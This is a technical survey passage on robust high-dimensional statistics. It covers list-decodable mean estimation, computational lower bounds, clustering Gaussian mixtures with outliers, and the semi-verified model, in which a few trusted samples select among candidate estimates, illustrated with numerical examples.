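The lower bound depends on the adversary being able to delete points. If the adversary can only add points, the clean part keeps its variance of 1 along v. By the same calculation as in the first example, the whole dataset can then have variance 1 only if the gap between the clean and corrupted means is at most 1/√(1 − ε). This puts the overall mean within ε/√(1 − ε) of μ, or 0.105 for ε = 0.1. With additions only, matching the first two moments therefore already limits a hidden shift to order ε. An adversary who can also delete clean points from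 the tails lowers the variance of the clean part, which allows a larger shift.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(ε) for an adversary who sees the data but only adds points. A filter that examines one direction at a time cannot reach this error, because a point becomes suspicious only when it is about √log(1/ε) from the rest, and the adversary can place all its points just inside that limit. But a clean point is very unlikely to be that far out in many perpendicular directions at once. The algorithm therefore examines a logarithmic number of directions together, which removes the outliers' influence everywhere except in a subspace small enough for an exhaustive method. For small ε, its error can be brought close to 1.8ε, while no method can guarantee less than about 1.25ε.

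For subgaussian data with a clean majority, Diakonikolas and colleagues report statistical query (SQ) lower bounds under which an error of order ε^(1−1/t) requires d^{Ω(t)} samples. A statistician who knows that the clean data are exactly N(μ, I) can avoid this requirement in the clean-majority setting, but the lower bound for list-decodable learning applies even to exactly Gaussian clean data.

### Low-degree polynomials and clustering

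Low-degree tests, another class of algorithms, compute a single low-degree polynomial from all nd numbers in the dataset. They compare its value with a threshold halfway between its averages under two hypotheses, such as "pure noise" and "hidden direction". The standard analysis counts a test as successful only if the gap between the averages is large compared with the polynomial's standard deviation. For hidden-direction problems, lower bounds in this model are essentially equivalent to SQ lower bounds. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) gives corresponding evidence against sum-of-squares algorithms for the hidden-direction problem, also called non-Gaussian component analysis.

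Low-degree bounds also apply to clustering. If the data come from K equally large groups, each group is a possible clean set with α = 1/K. Given a list whose error is well below the distance between group means, the statistician could sort most points correctly by assigning each to the nearest candidate. Any barrier to clustering therefore also applies to finding such a list.

The reverse is not true. If all groups have covariance I, an algorithm by Liu and Li can cluster in polynomial time at a squared separation of order (log K)^(1+c), for any fixed c > 0, which is close to the best possible. This does not contradict the SQ bound for lists, because the hidden-direction datasets use corrupted points with a different shape from the clean ones, such as variance 0.75 instead of 1 in the first example, which identity covariance rules out. If the groups are Gaussians that share an unknown covariance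 matrix, with variance at most 1 in every direction, this construction becomes possible again, and the known SQ and low-degree bounds are about as strong as for general subgaussian groups. If every group may have its own covariance matrix, SQ algorithms need time d^{Ω(K)}, even when the groups barely overlap and about K·log d samples contain enough information.

Liu and Li's algorithm needs (dK)^{C/c} samples, where C is a large unspecified constant. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, studied how many samples fast methods need when there are more groups than dimensions. In that setting, variance can be useless even without an adversary. For example, if 2d groups of equal size are centred at the same distance from the origin in both directions along each coordinate axis, the covariance matrix is a multiple of I and contains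 no information about the axes. In earlier work from 2026, Carpentier and Verzelen used error-correcting codes to place the centres so that higher moments also match those of unclustered data.

Their November 2026 paper considers centres drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. For d = 100 and K = 316, low-degree polynomials need about 10⁸ samples to cluster at a separation that grows more slowly than any power of K; earlier work had shown only that they need about 10⁷. With unlimited computing time, about 5,500 samples would be enough for a separation of order √log K. These figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors. Low-degree polynomials also succeed with about 10⁸ samples in this case, so that is roughly the number they require. A fast method that needs far fewer samples would have to use something other than low-degree polynomials.

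### Algorithms outside these classes

Many researchers had treated the failure of low-degree polynomials on a problem as a prediction that all fast algorithms would fail too. A conjecture made this precise for a wide class of symmetric testing problems, with a little noise added to the data. Carpentier and Verzelen report that Mao disproved the standard polynomial-time version of this conjecture in 2026. They still regard low-degree bounds as strong evidence of computational hardness, because for many problems no known polynomial-time algorithm does better than low-degree polynomials.

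For the hidden-direction problem, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, considered polynomial tests with any threshold and no condition on the polynomial's standard deviation. For some specially constructed distributions A that match t moments, they found a test of degree about log d that needs about d^(t/4) samples, whereas the SQ and low-degree bounds had suggested that about d^(t/2) are necessary. For d = 500 and t = 8, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these sample sizes are 250,000 and about 6 × 10¹⁰.

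Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved the first lower bounds for this larger class of tests, including one for list-decodable mean estimation. With noticeably fewer than d^(t/4) samples, a threshold test works only if its degree grows as a power of d. The test they found shows that the exponent t/4 cannot be improved in general. For t = 4, the bound is no higher than the d samples that any method needs, so it is evidence of a computational barrier only for larger t.

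Algebraic algorithms can also work where SQ methods fail. The classic example is Gaussian elimination, which recovers a hidden parity rule from noiseless examples by solving linear equations, whereas SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries. Another example is lattice reduction, which finds short combinations of vectors with whole-number coefficients. In clustering, it can find the hidden direction from about d + 1 points if every point lies exactly on one of two parallel planes and is Gaussian within its plane. However, it uses the exact digits of the data and tolerates only an exponentially small amount of noise. It does not work on the hard datasets for list decoding because their clean points have variance 1 along the hidden direction.

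## Recovering the means of a mixture of clusters

In many datasets, the points outside one population come from other populations rather than from corruption. A mixture of k clusters is a distribution in which each data point comes from cluster i with probability w_i, the cluster's share. A geneticist or an astronomer with such data may want the mean of every cluster, and a list-decoding algorithm can find them all at once.

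List-decodable mean estimation can recover the cluster means because one list covers every possible clean set. Any one cluster can count as the clean data and the rest as corruption, so if α, the assumed clean fraction, is at most the smallest cluster's share of the data, the list has a candidate near every cluster mean. For k equal clusters, α = 1/k.

Charikar and colleagues proposed treating the points outside any one cluster as corrupted. Their procedure ignored the fact that these points form tidy clusters too, but it could separate clusters almost as close together as those that the best efficient methods could separate using this fact. According to a 2021 paper on clustering by Diakonikolas and colleagues, however, the procedure could split the data into more than 2k groups instead of k.

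### From a list to clusters

A list usually has several candidates near some of the means and a few near none. The 2021 paper turns such a list into clusters. Here is a simplified version for k equal clusters with thin tails, where r is the error of the list and s is the smallest distance between two cluster means.

1. Assign each data point to its nearest candidate.
2. Put two points in the same cluster if their candidates are at most 10r apart.
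3. Estimate the mean of each cluster from its own points.

In 500 dimensions, a Gaussian point is about 22 from its own mean, while r may be only 5. Step 1 can still work because most of that distance is in directions that don't affect which candidate is nearest.

Take a point x from the cluster with mean μ. Let a be a candidate within r of μ, let b be the candidate nearest to x, and let v be the direction from a to b. Since x is at least as close to b as to a, it lies at or beyond the midpoint between them:

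‖b − a‖/2 ≤ v·(x − a) = v·(x − μ) + v·(μ − a).

The last term is at most r. The term before it is the random deviation of x along a single direction, and there is only one such direction per candidate. With 200 candidates and r = 5, the deviation exceeds r in at least one of these directions for fewer than one Gaussian point in 10,000. For all other points, b is within 4r of a and therefore within 5r of μ.

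Two points from the same cluster then have candidates at most 10r apart, and two points from different clusters have candidates at least s − 10r apart. Step 2 makes no mistakes with these points if s is greater than 20r. The published algorithm requires 34r because, to save time, it measures distances after a random projection onto about log n dimensions, which distorts them by up to 10%.

This calculation also assumes that the candidates do not depend on x. The algorithm therefore computes the list from a tenth of the data and uses it to cluster the other nine tenths. It then repeats this with a different tenth and matches the two sets of clusters by their overlap.

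Any method that relies on the list alone needs the cluster means to be separated by more than r. Suppose two clusters have means at −3 and 3 on a line and the list has error r = 4. A list containing only the candidate 0 satisfies the guarantee, because 0 is within 4 of both means, but every point in both clusters is then assigned to that candidate. Only a separation above 2r ensures that no candidate is within r of two cluster means.

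Once the clusters are separated, the error of the list no longer matters. With 500,000 points in ten equal Gaussian clusters and d = 500, each cluster has 50,000 points, and its sample mean has an error of about 0.1. If a few points may be in the wrong cluster, a robust estimator such as the filter can replace the sample mean.

The method also tolerates real outliers, up to a quarter of the smallest cluster's share. For each candidate, the algorithm counts the points assigned to it or to nearby candidates, and deletes the candidate if the count is below 90% of the smallest cluster's size. Outliers alone are too few to reach this threshold, so every remaining candidate is near a true mean. Tolerating outliers raises the required separation to 55r.

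### How far apart Gaussian clusters must be

For k equal clusters with covariance I, no method can do well if the separation s is of smaller order than √log k. A point is closer to a given other mean at distance s than to its own cluster's mean with probability Φ(−s/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If k = 10,000 and all the other means are at distance s, the expected number of closer means falls below one only when s exceeds about 7.4.

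Estimating the means without sorting the points into clusters doesn't avoid this limit. Regev and Vijayaraghavan proved in 2017 that two mixtures below this separation can have very different means even though their total variation distance is smaller than any fixed power of 1/k, so telling them apart takes more than polynomially many samples. With enough data, exact k-means, which chooses the k centres with the smallest total squared distance to the data, can cluster at separations of order √log k. But computing it is NP-hard in the worst case, as Carpentier and Verzelen note.

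The best polynomial-time method before 2017 was a spectral algorithm that Vempala and Wang published in 2002. It needed a separation of k^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. List-decoding improved on this because its error, about α^(−1/t) = k^(1/t), falls as the moment degree t rises. Fourth moments match k^(1/4), and higher moments do better. For any fixed c > 0, Diakonikolas and colleagues could therefore learn the means at separation k^c in polynomial time, with an exponent that grows as c shrinks. Two other groups obtained similar results at the same time with sum-of-squares. The 2017 algorithm still works at a separation of about (log k)^(3/2), but its running time then contains a factor of k^(log k), which is not polynomial.

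Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, attribute the extra running time to the tables of t-th moments. These tables have d^t entries, and t must increase as the separation shrinks. Their algorithm uses high moments without writing down the tables.

The algorithm takes two data points x and x′ and computes z = (x − x′)/√2. If both come from the same cluster, z has mean 0. Otherwise the mean m of z has length at least s/√2. After a correction for the Gaussian noise, the t-th moments of z form the tensor m ⊗ … ⊗ m with t factors, whose length is ‖m‖^t. Raising ‖m‖ to a high power makes the difference between the two cases very large. For example, if ‖m‖ = log k and t = log k/log log k, then ‖m‖^t = k.

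Each pair of clusters has only one such tensor, up to sign. Ten clusters have 45 pairs, so the tensors lie in a space of 45 dimensions, which the algorithm finds one degree at a time. Once it can compress tensors of degree t − 1 to 45 numbers, it combines these with the 500 coordinates of one more factor. This gives 45 × 500 = 22,500 numbers, and an eigenvalue computation compresses them to 45 again. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for separation (log k)^(1/2+c), for any fixed c > 0.

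Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, extended the technique and reached the optimal separation, of order √log k, in polynomial time. They assume that the largest distance between two means is at most a constant times the smallest. Li and Liu avoided this assumption with a recursive procedure for mixtures in which the distances between means vary widely. Diakonikolas and Kane expect the procedure to work for their algorithm too.

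The table compares the separations, leaving out constants and, for the spectral method, logarithmic factors.

| Method for k equal Gaussian clusters | Separation | k = 10,000 | k = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, 2002 | k^(1/4) | 10 | 100 |
| List-decoding, 2017, with c = 1/8 | k^c | 3.2 | 10 |
| Implicit moments, 2021, with c = 0.1 | (log k)^(1/2+c) | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Implicit moments, 2024, comparable distances | √log k | 3.0 | 4.3 |

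The last three rows hardly differ at k = 10,000, so the later improvements matter mainly for the theory of what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve.

Both implicit-moment results assume round clusters. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) points out that, for unknown covariances up to I, statistical query algorithms need time d^{Ω(1/c)} at separation k^c. List-decoding is therefore close to the best one can expect in that setting.

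### Clusters with bounded covariance

If the clusters are only known to have variance at most 1 in every direction, the required separation rises to order √k. An example with k = 101 clusters shows why. Let e₁, …, e₁₀₁ be perpendicular unit vectors. A point from cluster i is 10(e_i + e_j), where j is equally likely to be any of the other 100 indices. The variance is at most 1 in every direction, and any two cluster means are about 14 apart. Yet the point 10(e₁ + e₂) is equally likely to come from cluster 1 or cluster 2, and every other point is ambiguous in the same way. So even with the exact means, no method can sort more than about half of the points correctly.

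A separation well above √k is enough to sort most points into the right clusters. The candidates span a subspace of O(k) dimensions that passes close to every cluster mean. Within this subspace, a point's squared distance from its cluster's mean averages at most O(k), since each direction contributes at most 1. Most points are therefore within O(√k) of their own cluster's mean and further from all the others.

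Diakonikolas and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to cluster 99% of the points correctly at separation √k, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods for bounded covariance needed a separation of order k, which for 100 clusters means 100 instead of 10. The running time is O(n^(1+c)·max(k, d)) for any fixed c > 0, which is almost linear in the size of the data if k is at most d. For larger k, the factor k may be unavoidable, because even comparing n points with k known centres seems to take about nk operations.

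These results set the required separation by the widest cluster, which can be far too strict. Suppose one of three equal clusters has variance 1 in hundreds of directions, and the other two are single points 0.2 apart, far from the first. The three clusters are easy to tell apart, but 0.2 is well below the required distance. Principal component analysis also fails, because the wide cluster adds 1/3 to the variance in each of its hundreds of directions, while the gap between the two tight clusters adds only about 0.007 in its own direction, which therefore ranks near the bottom.

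*Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) measures the separation of each pair of clusters relative to the spreads of those two clusters. Its polynomial-time algorithm needs the means of clusters i and j to be at least a constant times (σ_i + σ_j)√k apart, where σ_i is the largest standard deviation of cluster i in any direction. The algorithm starts with a list of candidate means. For each candidate and each plausible spread, it solves a convex program to test whether enough data points could form a cluster of that spread there. It then prunes the candidates and returns k groups that each match a true cluster up to about 5% of its points. It needs about dk² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

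When the clusters have unequal shares, the data may not determine the correct answer. In an example from the same paper, a quarter of the data sits at each of four locations, which form two close pairs far from each other. The statistician knows that there are three clusters, each with at least a quarter of the data. One pair must therefore be a single cluster with half of the data, but it could be either pair. The algorithm returns the four small groups, which someone with more information could merge correctly.

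Assumptions stronger than bounded variance but weaker than Gaussian tails allow smaller separations when k is large. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, found sum-of-squares certificates for any distribution with a bounded t-th moment, for even t, though the bounds include a factor that grows slowly with d. They obtain lists with error of order d^(1/4−1/(2t))/α^(2/t). For d = 500 and t = 8, this is about 18 at k = 1,000, compared with 32 for methods that assume only bounded variance. At k = 100, both are about 10.

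### Mixtures without any separation

Some mixtures can be learned even if their clusters overlap too much to sort the points. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for clusters that share a known shape whose characteristic function φ shrinks slowly, such as the Laplace distribution. As under mean-shift contamination, dividing the characteristic function of the data by φ cancels the noise. This leaves a sum of k waves, w₁e^{iω·μ₁} + … + w_ke^{iω·μ_k}, and each cluster mean is the frequency of one wave. The algorithm finds these frequencies with a version of the Fourier transform for high dimensions. The number of samples is polynomial in d, k and 1/s, so closer means require more data, but there is no minimum distance. The method doesn't work for Gaussian clusters, because their φ shrinks too fast. For a mixture of both kinds, Kalavasis and colleagues combine it with sum-of-squares, but the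 Gaussian clusters must then be well separated from each other and from the rest.

Another way to avoid the limit for Gaussians is to estimate the overall distribution instead of the means. *Optimal recovery from moments and polynomial-time density estimation for Gaussian location mixtures* (Do and Dao, November 2026) gave the first algorithm that does this in time polynomial in d, k and the inverse of the desired accuracy, for any means and any shares. The best earlier method without restrictions on the means took quasi-polynomial time.

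Their algorithm divides space into cells around a set of anchor points, which play a similar role to the candidates in a list. Every cluster mean has an anchor nearby, but the anchor may be further away if the cluster is small. To use the same data for choosing cells and for estimating what is in them, the algorithm draws Gaussian noise g for each point X and computes X + g and X − g, which are independent given the cluster that X came from. It uses X + g to determine the cell and X − g to compute the estimate, so the choice of cell does not bias the result.

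The output is a program that generates new points with almost the right distribution, but the distribution of these points need not be a mixture of k Gaussians. *Sharp proper estimation of fixed-component Gaussian location mixtures in polynomial time* (2026) returns a mixture of k Gaussians whose distance from the true distribution is of order √(d/n). But it treats k as fixed and requires all the means to lie within a fixed distance of the origin. As Regev and Vijayaraghavan pointed out, two mixtures can be almost identical as distributions and still have different means, and neither algorithm avoids this problem.

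### When outliers outnumber a small cluster

The clustering methods above allow for outliers only if they are much rarer than the smallest cluster. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures in which a fraction ε of the data comes from a distribution that an adversary chooses, and the smallest cluster's share, w_min, may be below ε.

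Suppose three clusters contain 50%, 20% and 10% of the data and the other 20% are outliers. The adversary can use the outliers to make two copies of the smallest cluster, far from everything else and from each other. The data then contain five clusters, with shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Any of the last three could be the real one, so a list of four candidates risks missing a true mean. In general, the adversary can make ε/w_min copies, rounded down if necessary, so a list needs at least

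k + ε/w_min

candidates, which is 3 + 0.2/0.1 = 5 here.

An ordinary list-decoding algorithm would return a longer list than this. It has to set α = 0.1 to find the smallest cluster, and it treats the other real clusters as corruption, so its list has on the order of 1/α = 10 candidates. For Gaussian clusters, its error bound is of order √log(1/α) for every cluster, including the one with half of the data. Lowering α to find even smaller clusters makes the bound worse for the large ones.

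Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage algorithm. The statistician needs to know a lower bound w_low on the shares, but not ε or the shares themselves. The outer stage divides the data into subsets that each contain at most one real cluster.

1. Run a list-decoding algorithm with clean fraction w_low. Each true mean then has a candidate within some distance D.
2. For each candidate, find the points within D of it and the points within 3D, using a suitable measure of distance.
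3. Consider only candidates whose larger group has at most twice as many points as the smaller one. Among these, choose the candidate with the largest smaller group. Save its larger group as a subset, but delete only the smaller group from the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidate qualifies, and save the remaining points as a last subset.

The two distances keep clusters intact because, if a smaller group contains a noticeable part of a cluster, the larger group around it contains nearly all of that cluster. The subsets may overlap, but each round deletes at least half as many points as it saves. With some further arguments, this limits the combined size of all the subsets to n + O(εn).

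In the example with two fake clusters, the outer stage saves five subsets, one for each visible cluster. If the adversary instead scatters all its points around the 10% cluster, that cluster's subset contains 30% of the data, and a third of the points in it are clean. In general, a subset consists of O(εn) other points and one cluster that makes up a fraction w of the data, so its clean fraction is at least of order w/(w + ε).

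The inner stage looks for the mean in each subset. It cannot measure the clean fraction, because the outliers may form a larger cluster than the real one, so it runs a list-decoding algorithm with many guesses for it, from w_low (rescaled to the size of the subset) up to about a third. It labels each candidate with the guess that produced it, and keeps the candidate only if the guessed fraction of points is nearby and the candidate is far enough from the others it keeps. The combined list from all subsets has k + O(ε/w_low) candidates.

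The error bound for a Gaussian cluster with share w is of order √log((w + ε)/w), apart from a small term that depends on w_low. The table gives this bound for the example, without constants, next to the bound for an ordinary list.

| Cluster's share | Clean fraction w/(w + ε) | Two-stage bound | Ordinary list, α = 0.1 | Ordinary list, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
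| 20% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Lowering w_low to look for smaller clusters barely changes the two-stage bound, so the main drawback is a longer list. If a cluster makes up at least 99.9% of its subset by this measure, a robust estimator for data with a clean majority further reduces the error in the estimate of the cluster's mean, to the order that the filter achieves for Gaussian data.

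This bound is the best possible for a short list. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that if a cluster is smaller than ε, an error of smaller order requires a list whose length is either exponential in d or greater than any fixed power of (w + ε)/w. The Gaussian guarantee also assumes that the cluster means are at least a constant times √log(1/w_low) apart, and it requires on the order of d^{O(log(1/w_low))} samples because the list-decoding step uses high moments. The two stages work with other list-decoding algorithms, and the paper's experiments use a much faster one.

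The guarantee covers every real cluster, but it does not identify which candidates are real. In the example, three of the five candidates represent clusters of the same size and shape, and choosing among them at random picks the real one a third of the time. Size may not distinguish real clusters from fake ones either, since the adversary could put all its points into one cluster as large as the second real one. A statistician who doesn't know k cannot be sure there are any outliers, because the same data could come from five real clusters.

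## Choosing from the list with trusted data

A little outside information can often show which candidate on a list is right. If two equally large clusters have centres 2,000 apart, a single sample known to be clean shows which cluster holds the clean data.

Charikar and colleagues formalised this as the semi-verified model, in which the statistician has the same untrusted data as in list-decodable learning, plus k trusted points guaranteed to come from the clean distribution. The name refers to semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. The model suits crowdsourced ratings and cheap sensors, where checking every entry costs too much but an expert can check a few.

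A method for list-decodable learning also solves the semi-verified problem, because about log L trusted points are enough to pick a good candidate from a list of L. Conversely, a semi-verified method that needs k trusted points can produce a list when the statistician has none. The statistician draws k random points from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were trusted, adds the answer to a list, and repeats. All k points are clean with probability about α^k, so a list of order (1/α)^k answers probably contains a good one. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, one attempt in 1,000 uses only clean points, and 4,600 attempts include at least one such attempt with probability 99%.

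### The selection test

Chen and colleagues describe a simple test for Gaussian data. Suppose that one candidate, a*, is within r of μ.

1. Average the k trusted samples.
2. For every pair of candidates at least 4r apart, project this average onto the line through both. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint wins.
3. Return any candidate that wins all its comparisons.

Suppose a* is compared with a candidate at distance 4r or more. Their midpoint is at least 2r from a*, and the projection of μ onto the line through them is within r of a*. The projection is therefore on a*'s side of the midpoint and at least r from it, so a* can lose only if the trusted average has an error of at least r along that line. If a* wins all its comparisons, any other undefeated candidate is less than 4r from a*, and so within 5r of μ.

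The winner of each comparison is the candidate closer to the trusted average, so the statistician can skip the comparisons and return the candidate closest to that average.

In a list of 20 candidates with r = 1, a* takes part in at most 19 comparisons. To keep the total risk below 1%, each comparison may fail with probability at most 0.05%. The average of k samples has standard deviation 1/√k along any fixed line, so r√k must be at least 3.28, which gives k = 11. A list of 20,000 candidates requires only 24 trusted samples. For a list of L candidates, k grows like log(L)/r².

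This calculation does not depend on the dimension d. When d = 10,000, the average of 11 trusted samples is at a distance of about 30 from μ, but nearly all of that error is in directions that don't affect the comparisons. Without a list, error in every direction matters, so estimating μ to within r takes about d/r² trusted samples.

| Error to reach | Trusted samples with a list of 20 | Averaging alone, d = 500 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
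|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (list error r = 1) | 11 | 20 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 (list error r = 0.1) | 1,073 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

The advantage at d = 500 looks small because the table uses the worst-case error of 5r. If all the other candidates are at least 4r from a*, the test returns a* itself. The error in the first row is then 1, and averaging alone would need 500 samples to match it.

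### When one clean sample is enough

Hopkins and colleagues remark that a single clean sample can select the correct candidate, even though it is too noisy to estimate the mean. This works if the list's error is large compared with one sample's spread along a line.

For Gaussian data with α = 0.1, the packing argument gives at most 20 candidates and r = 4.7. A clean sample deviates by more than 4.7 in a given direction with probability about one in a million, so a* almost certainly wins all its comparisons. The selected candidate is then within 23.5 of μ, while in 10,000 dimensions the sample is about 100 from μ. In 500 dimensions the sample is only 22.4 away, so the worst-case guarantee is no better than using the sample as the estimate.

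One sample can also be enough under bounded covariance. The packing argument gives at most 2/α candidates and r = 4/√α. By Chebyshev's inequality, a clean sample deviates by r or more along a given line with probability at most 1/r² = α/16. Over 2/α comparisons, these probabilities add up to at most 1/8. A single clean sample is therefore enough to select a candidate within 5r of μ with probability at least 7/8, for any α and d.

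A more accurate list needs more trusted samples. With 20 candidates and r = 0.5, the Gaussian calculation gives 43.

### The cost of higher accuracy

Chen and colleagues apply the same test to their longer, more accurate lists, which again takes on the order of log(L)/r² trusted samples. Since log L is of order log²(1/α)/r², the test needs on the order of log²(1/α)/r⁴ trusted samples. Halving the error takes 16 times as many trusted samples, compared with four times as many for averaging. Ignoring constants, the list therefore requires fewer trusted samples than averaging only if d is larger than log²(1/α)/r². For α = 0.1, this threshold is 21 dimensions at r = 0.5 and 530 at r = 0.1.

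The guessing argument gives a lower bound on k, the number of trusted samples needed. A method that needs k trusted samples yields a list of about (1/α)^k candidates, and Chen and colleagues proved a minimum length for such a list in high dimensions. So k must be at least of order log(1/α)/r². For α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the lower and upper bounds are about 9 and 85, again ignoring constants. The bounds meet when r is about √log(1/α), which is the error of a short list, and one trusted sample is then enough.

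*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies a more general problem in which each data point has its own known probability of corruption. In the semi-verified case, this probability is 0 for the trusted points and, say, 0.9 for the others. The paper's estimator discards points whose corruption probability is above a chosen threshold and takes a Tukey median of the rest. In one dimension, no method can improve on this estimator by more than a constant factor. If the untrusted points have a corruption probability of at least one half, an adversary can make them look the same whether the mean is δ or −δ, so only the trusted points help distinguish the two means.

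In high dimensions, discarding the untrusted points leaves an error of order √(d/k), which grows with d. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this cannot be optimal, because list-based methods avoid the dependence on d. The statistician can use the untrusted data to avoid estimating the mean in all d directions, but still needs trusted data to estimate it along a single line.

### Choosing which points to verify

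In the semi-verified model, the learner receives clean points that it did not choose. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, let the learner pick points from the untrusted data and check whether each one is clean. Checking k/α random points yields about k trusted ones, so at α = 0.1, getting 11 trusted points takes about 110 checks.

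For some problems, choosing which points to check works much better. Suppose the task is to decide whether a clean distribution over a million values is uniform or far from uniform. With clean data alone, this takes on the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000 samples. In the semi-verified model, a learner needs just as many trusted samples, because an adversary can make the untrusted data look the same whether or not the clean distribution is uniform. A uniform distribution produces the fewest repeated values, so a learner who can choose can check only points whose value occurs more than once. About 250,000 untrusted samples and four checks are then enough, ignoring factors that depend on α and the required accuracy.

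Choosing from a list does not help with the simplest mean, the bias of a coin. Black and Ye prove that estimating it to within r takes about 1/(αr²) checks, as many as when points are checked at random. They leave open whether any method for estimating high-dimensional means needs fewer checks than verifying enough points to run a standard estimator. Choosing from a list gives a partial answer. With α = 0.1, d = 10,000 and the list of 20 candidates with r = 1, reaching an error of 5 takes about 110 checks, instead of 4,000 with a standard estimator.

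### Crowdsourcing with a reliable minority

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) applies the semi-verified model to ratings. Each of M items has a true-or-false answer, and each rater judges b items chosen at random. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that each of their answers is independently wrong with probability at most p < 1/2. The others may answer anything and may collude. The statistician also learns the true answers for a few randomly chosen items.

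If α is greater than 1/(2 − 2p)^b, the statistician can recover all but a small share of the M answers, and the number of verified answers needed does not depend on M. For b = 10, the reliable raters must make up more than 1/1,024 of the total if they never err, 1/357 if they err 10% of the time, and 1/58 if they err 25% of the time.

To see why, suppose that reliable raters make no mistakes, and take any ten items, which have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If more than 1/1,024 of the raters are reliable, the true pattern has more than a 1/1,024 share of the responses. The shares add up to 1, so at least one other pattern has a share of 1/1,024 or less. The statistician can therefore rule out at least one wrong pattern for every set of ten items, and never rules out the true one. If exactly 1/1,024 of the raters are reliable, the others can make all patterns equally common, and the ratings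 contain no information.

These exclusions leave only a few substantially different solutions. For example, if the ratings show that the items are either all true or all false, one verified answer decides which. In general, a list of solutions whose length does not depend on M covers every remaining possibility up to a small share of errors. The statistician picks the solution that agrees with the most verified answers.

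The number of verified answers needed is constant but can be large. For 5% errors and 99% confidence, the list argument needs about 700 at b = 10, ignoring constant factors, but the search takes time of order M^b or more. The paper's linear-time algorithm needs about 100 million at b = 10 and 1,500 at b = 2. Both methods also need on the order of M^b raters so that every set of b items has enough ratings. For 1,000 items, that means a million raters at b = 2 and 10³⁰ at b = 10. The 1/1,024 threshold is therefore a theoretical limit. In the feasible case of b = 2, more than a quarter of the raters must be reliable.

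The unreliable raters may be honest people outside the group being studied. Meister and Valiant give the example of a company with an old customer survey that did not record who was a student. To learn what students like, the company could hire some students to rate a few random products and use their answers to extract student preferences from the survey. This assumes that students agree with each other apart from independent errors, which is false if groups of students have different tastes.

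Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, need far fewer workers because their algorithm chooses its questions. They train a classifier on labels from a crowd that may be mostly adversarial, and can consult an expert who is always right. Suppose 20% of the workers are reliable and each mislabels any given example with probability 1%. The adversarial workers and the reliable ones who err then make up at most 80.2% of the crowd, so a label chosen by a larger majority must be correct. If neither label has such a majority, at least 19.8% of the workers chose each one, and the algorithm asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong. Few of the removed workers are reliable, and after several such questions the reliable workers are the majority.

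The expert answers a constant number of questions, and the crowd supplies only a constant multiple of the labels that error-free learning would need. However, the proof requires the reliable workers' error rate to be below α/16, or 1.25% in this example, and assumes that the adversary can corrupt labels but not examples.

### Where the trusted samples come from

The trusted samples must come from the same distribution as the clean data. The selection test tolerates a small mismatch. If the mean of the trusted samples is a distance h from μ, the same calculation for 20 candidates gives an error of at most

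3r + 2h + 6.6/√k.

With r = 1 and k = 11, a mismatch of h = 1 raises the bound from 5 to 7. But if the mismatch points towards a fake cluster and exceeds half the distance to it, the test will probably choose the fake cluster. In the survey example, the newly hired students may have different tastes from the students who answered years earlier. The old data may not be enough to detect the difference, because they are consistent with several answers.

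The adversary must not control any of the trusted samples either, because one planted point among 11 can move their average anywhere. Letting each trusted sample vote separately in every comparison limits the damage but requires more samples.

The selection test can fail even with genuine trusted samples if the adversary sees them before choosing the fake data. With d = 10,000 and k = 11, the adversary can centre a fake cluster on the trusted average, which is about 30 from μ. The candidate for that cluster is the closest to the average, so the test selects it. The proof of the test rules this out by assuming that the trusted samples are independent of the list. The statistician can meet this assumption by collecting the trusted samples after the untrusted data are fixed, or by keeping them secret until then.

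Auditing a random subset of the untrusted data avoids both the mismatch and the leak. The clean points in the audit are a random sample of all the clean points, and the adversary cannot know which points the auditor will pick. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) uses such an audit to correct an automatic classifier that scores every point from 0 (fake) to 1 (clean). Suppose the scores of 10,000 points add up to 6,000. The scores of 100 audited points add up to 60, but only 40 of those points are clean. The correction is (10,000/100) × (40 − 60) = −2,000, so the estimated number of clean points is 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000.

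Gligić and Farahi apply the same correction to sums that measure the distance between two distributions. The corrected sums are right on average, no matter how poor the scores are. Their guarantee for the distance itself uses bounded functions of the data, which limit the effect of any single point. A mean has no such limit, so one extreme fake point with a positive score could ruin the estimate if the audit missed it.

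Their guarantee also requires a uniformly random audit and error-free labels. Small labelling errors matter more when clean data are rare. If an auditor accepts every clean point but also 5% of the fake ones, 31% of the resulting "trusted" sample is fake at α = 0.1, and 83% is fake at α = 0.01.

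## Tests on simulated data

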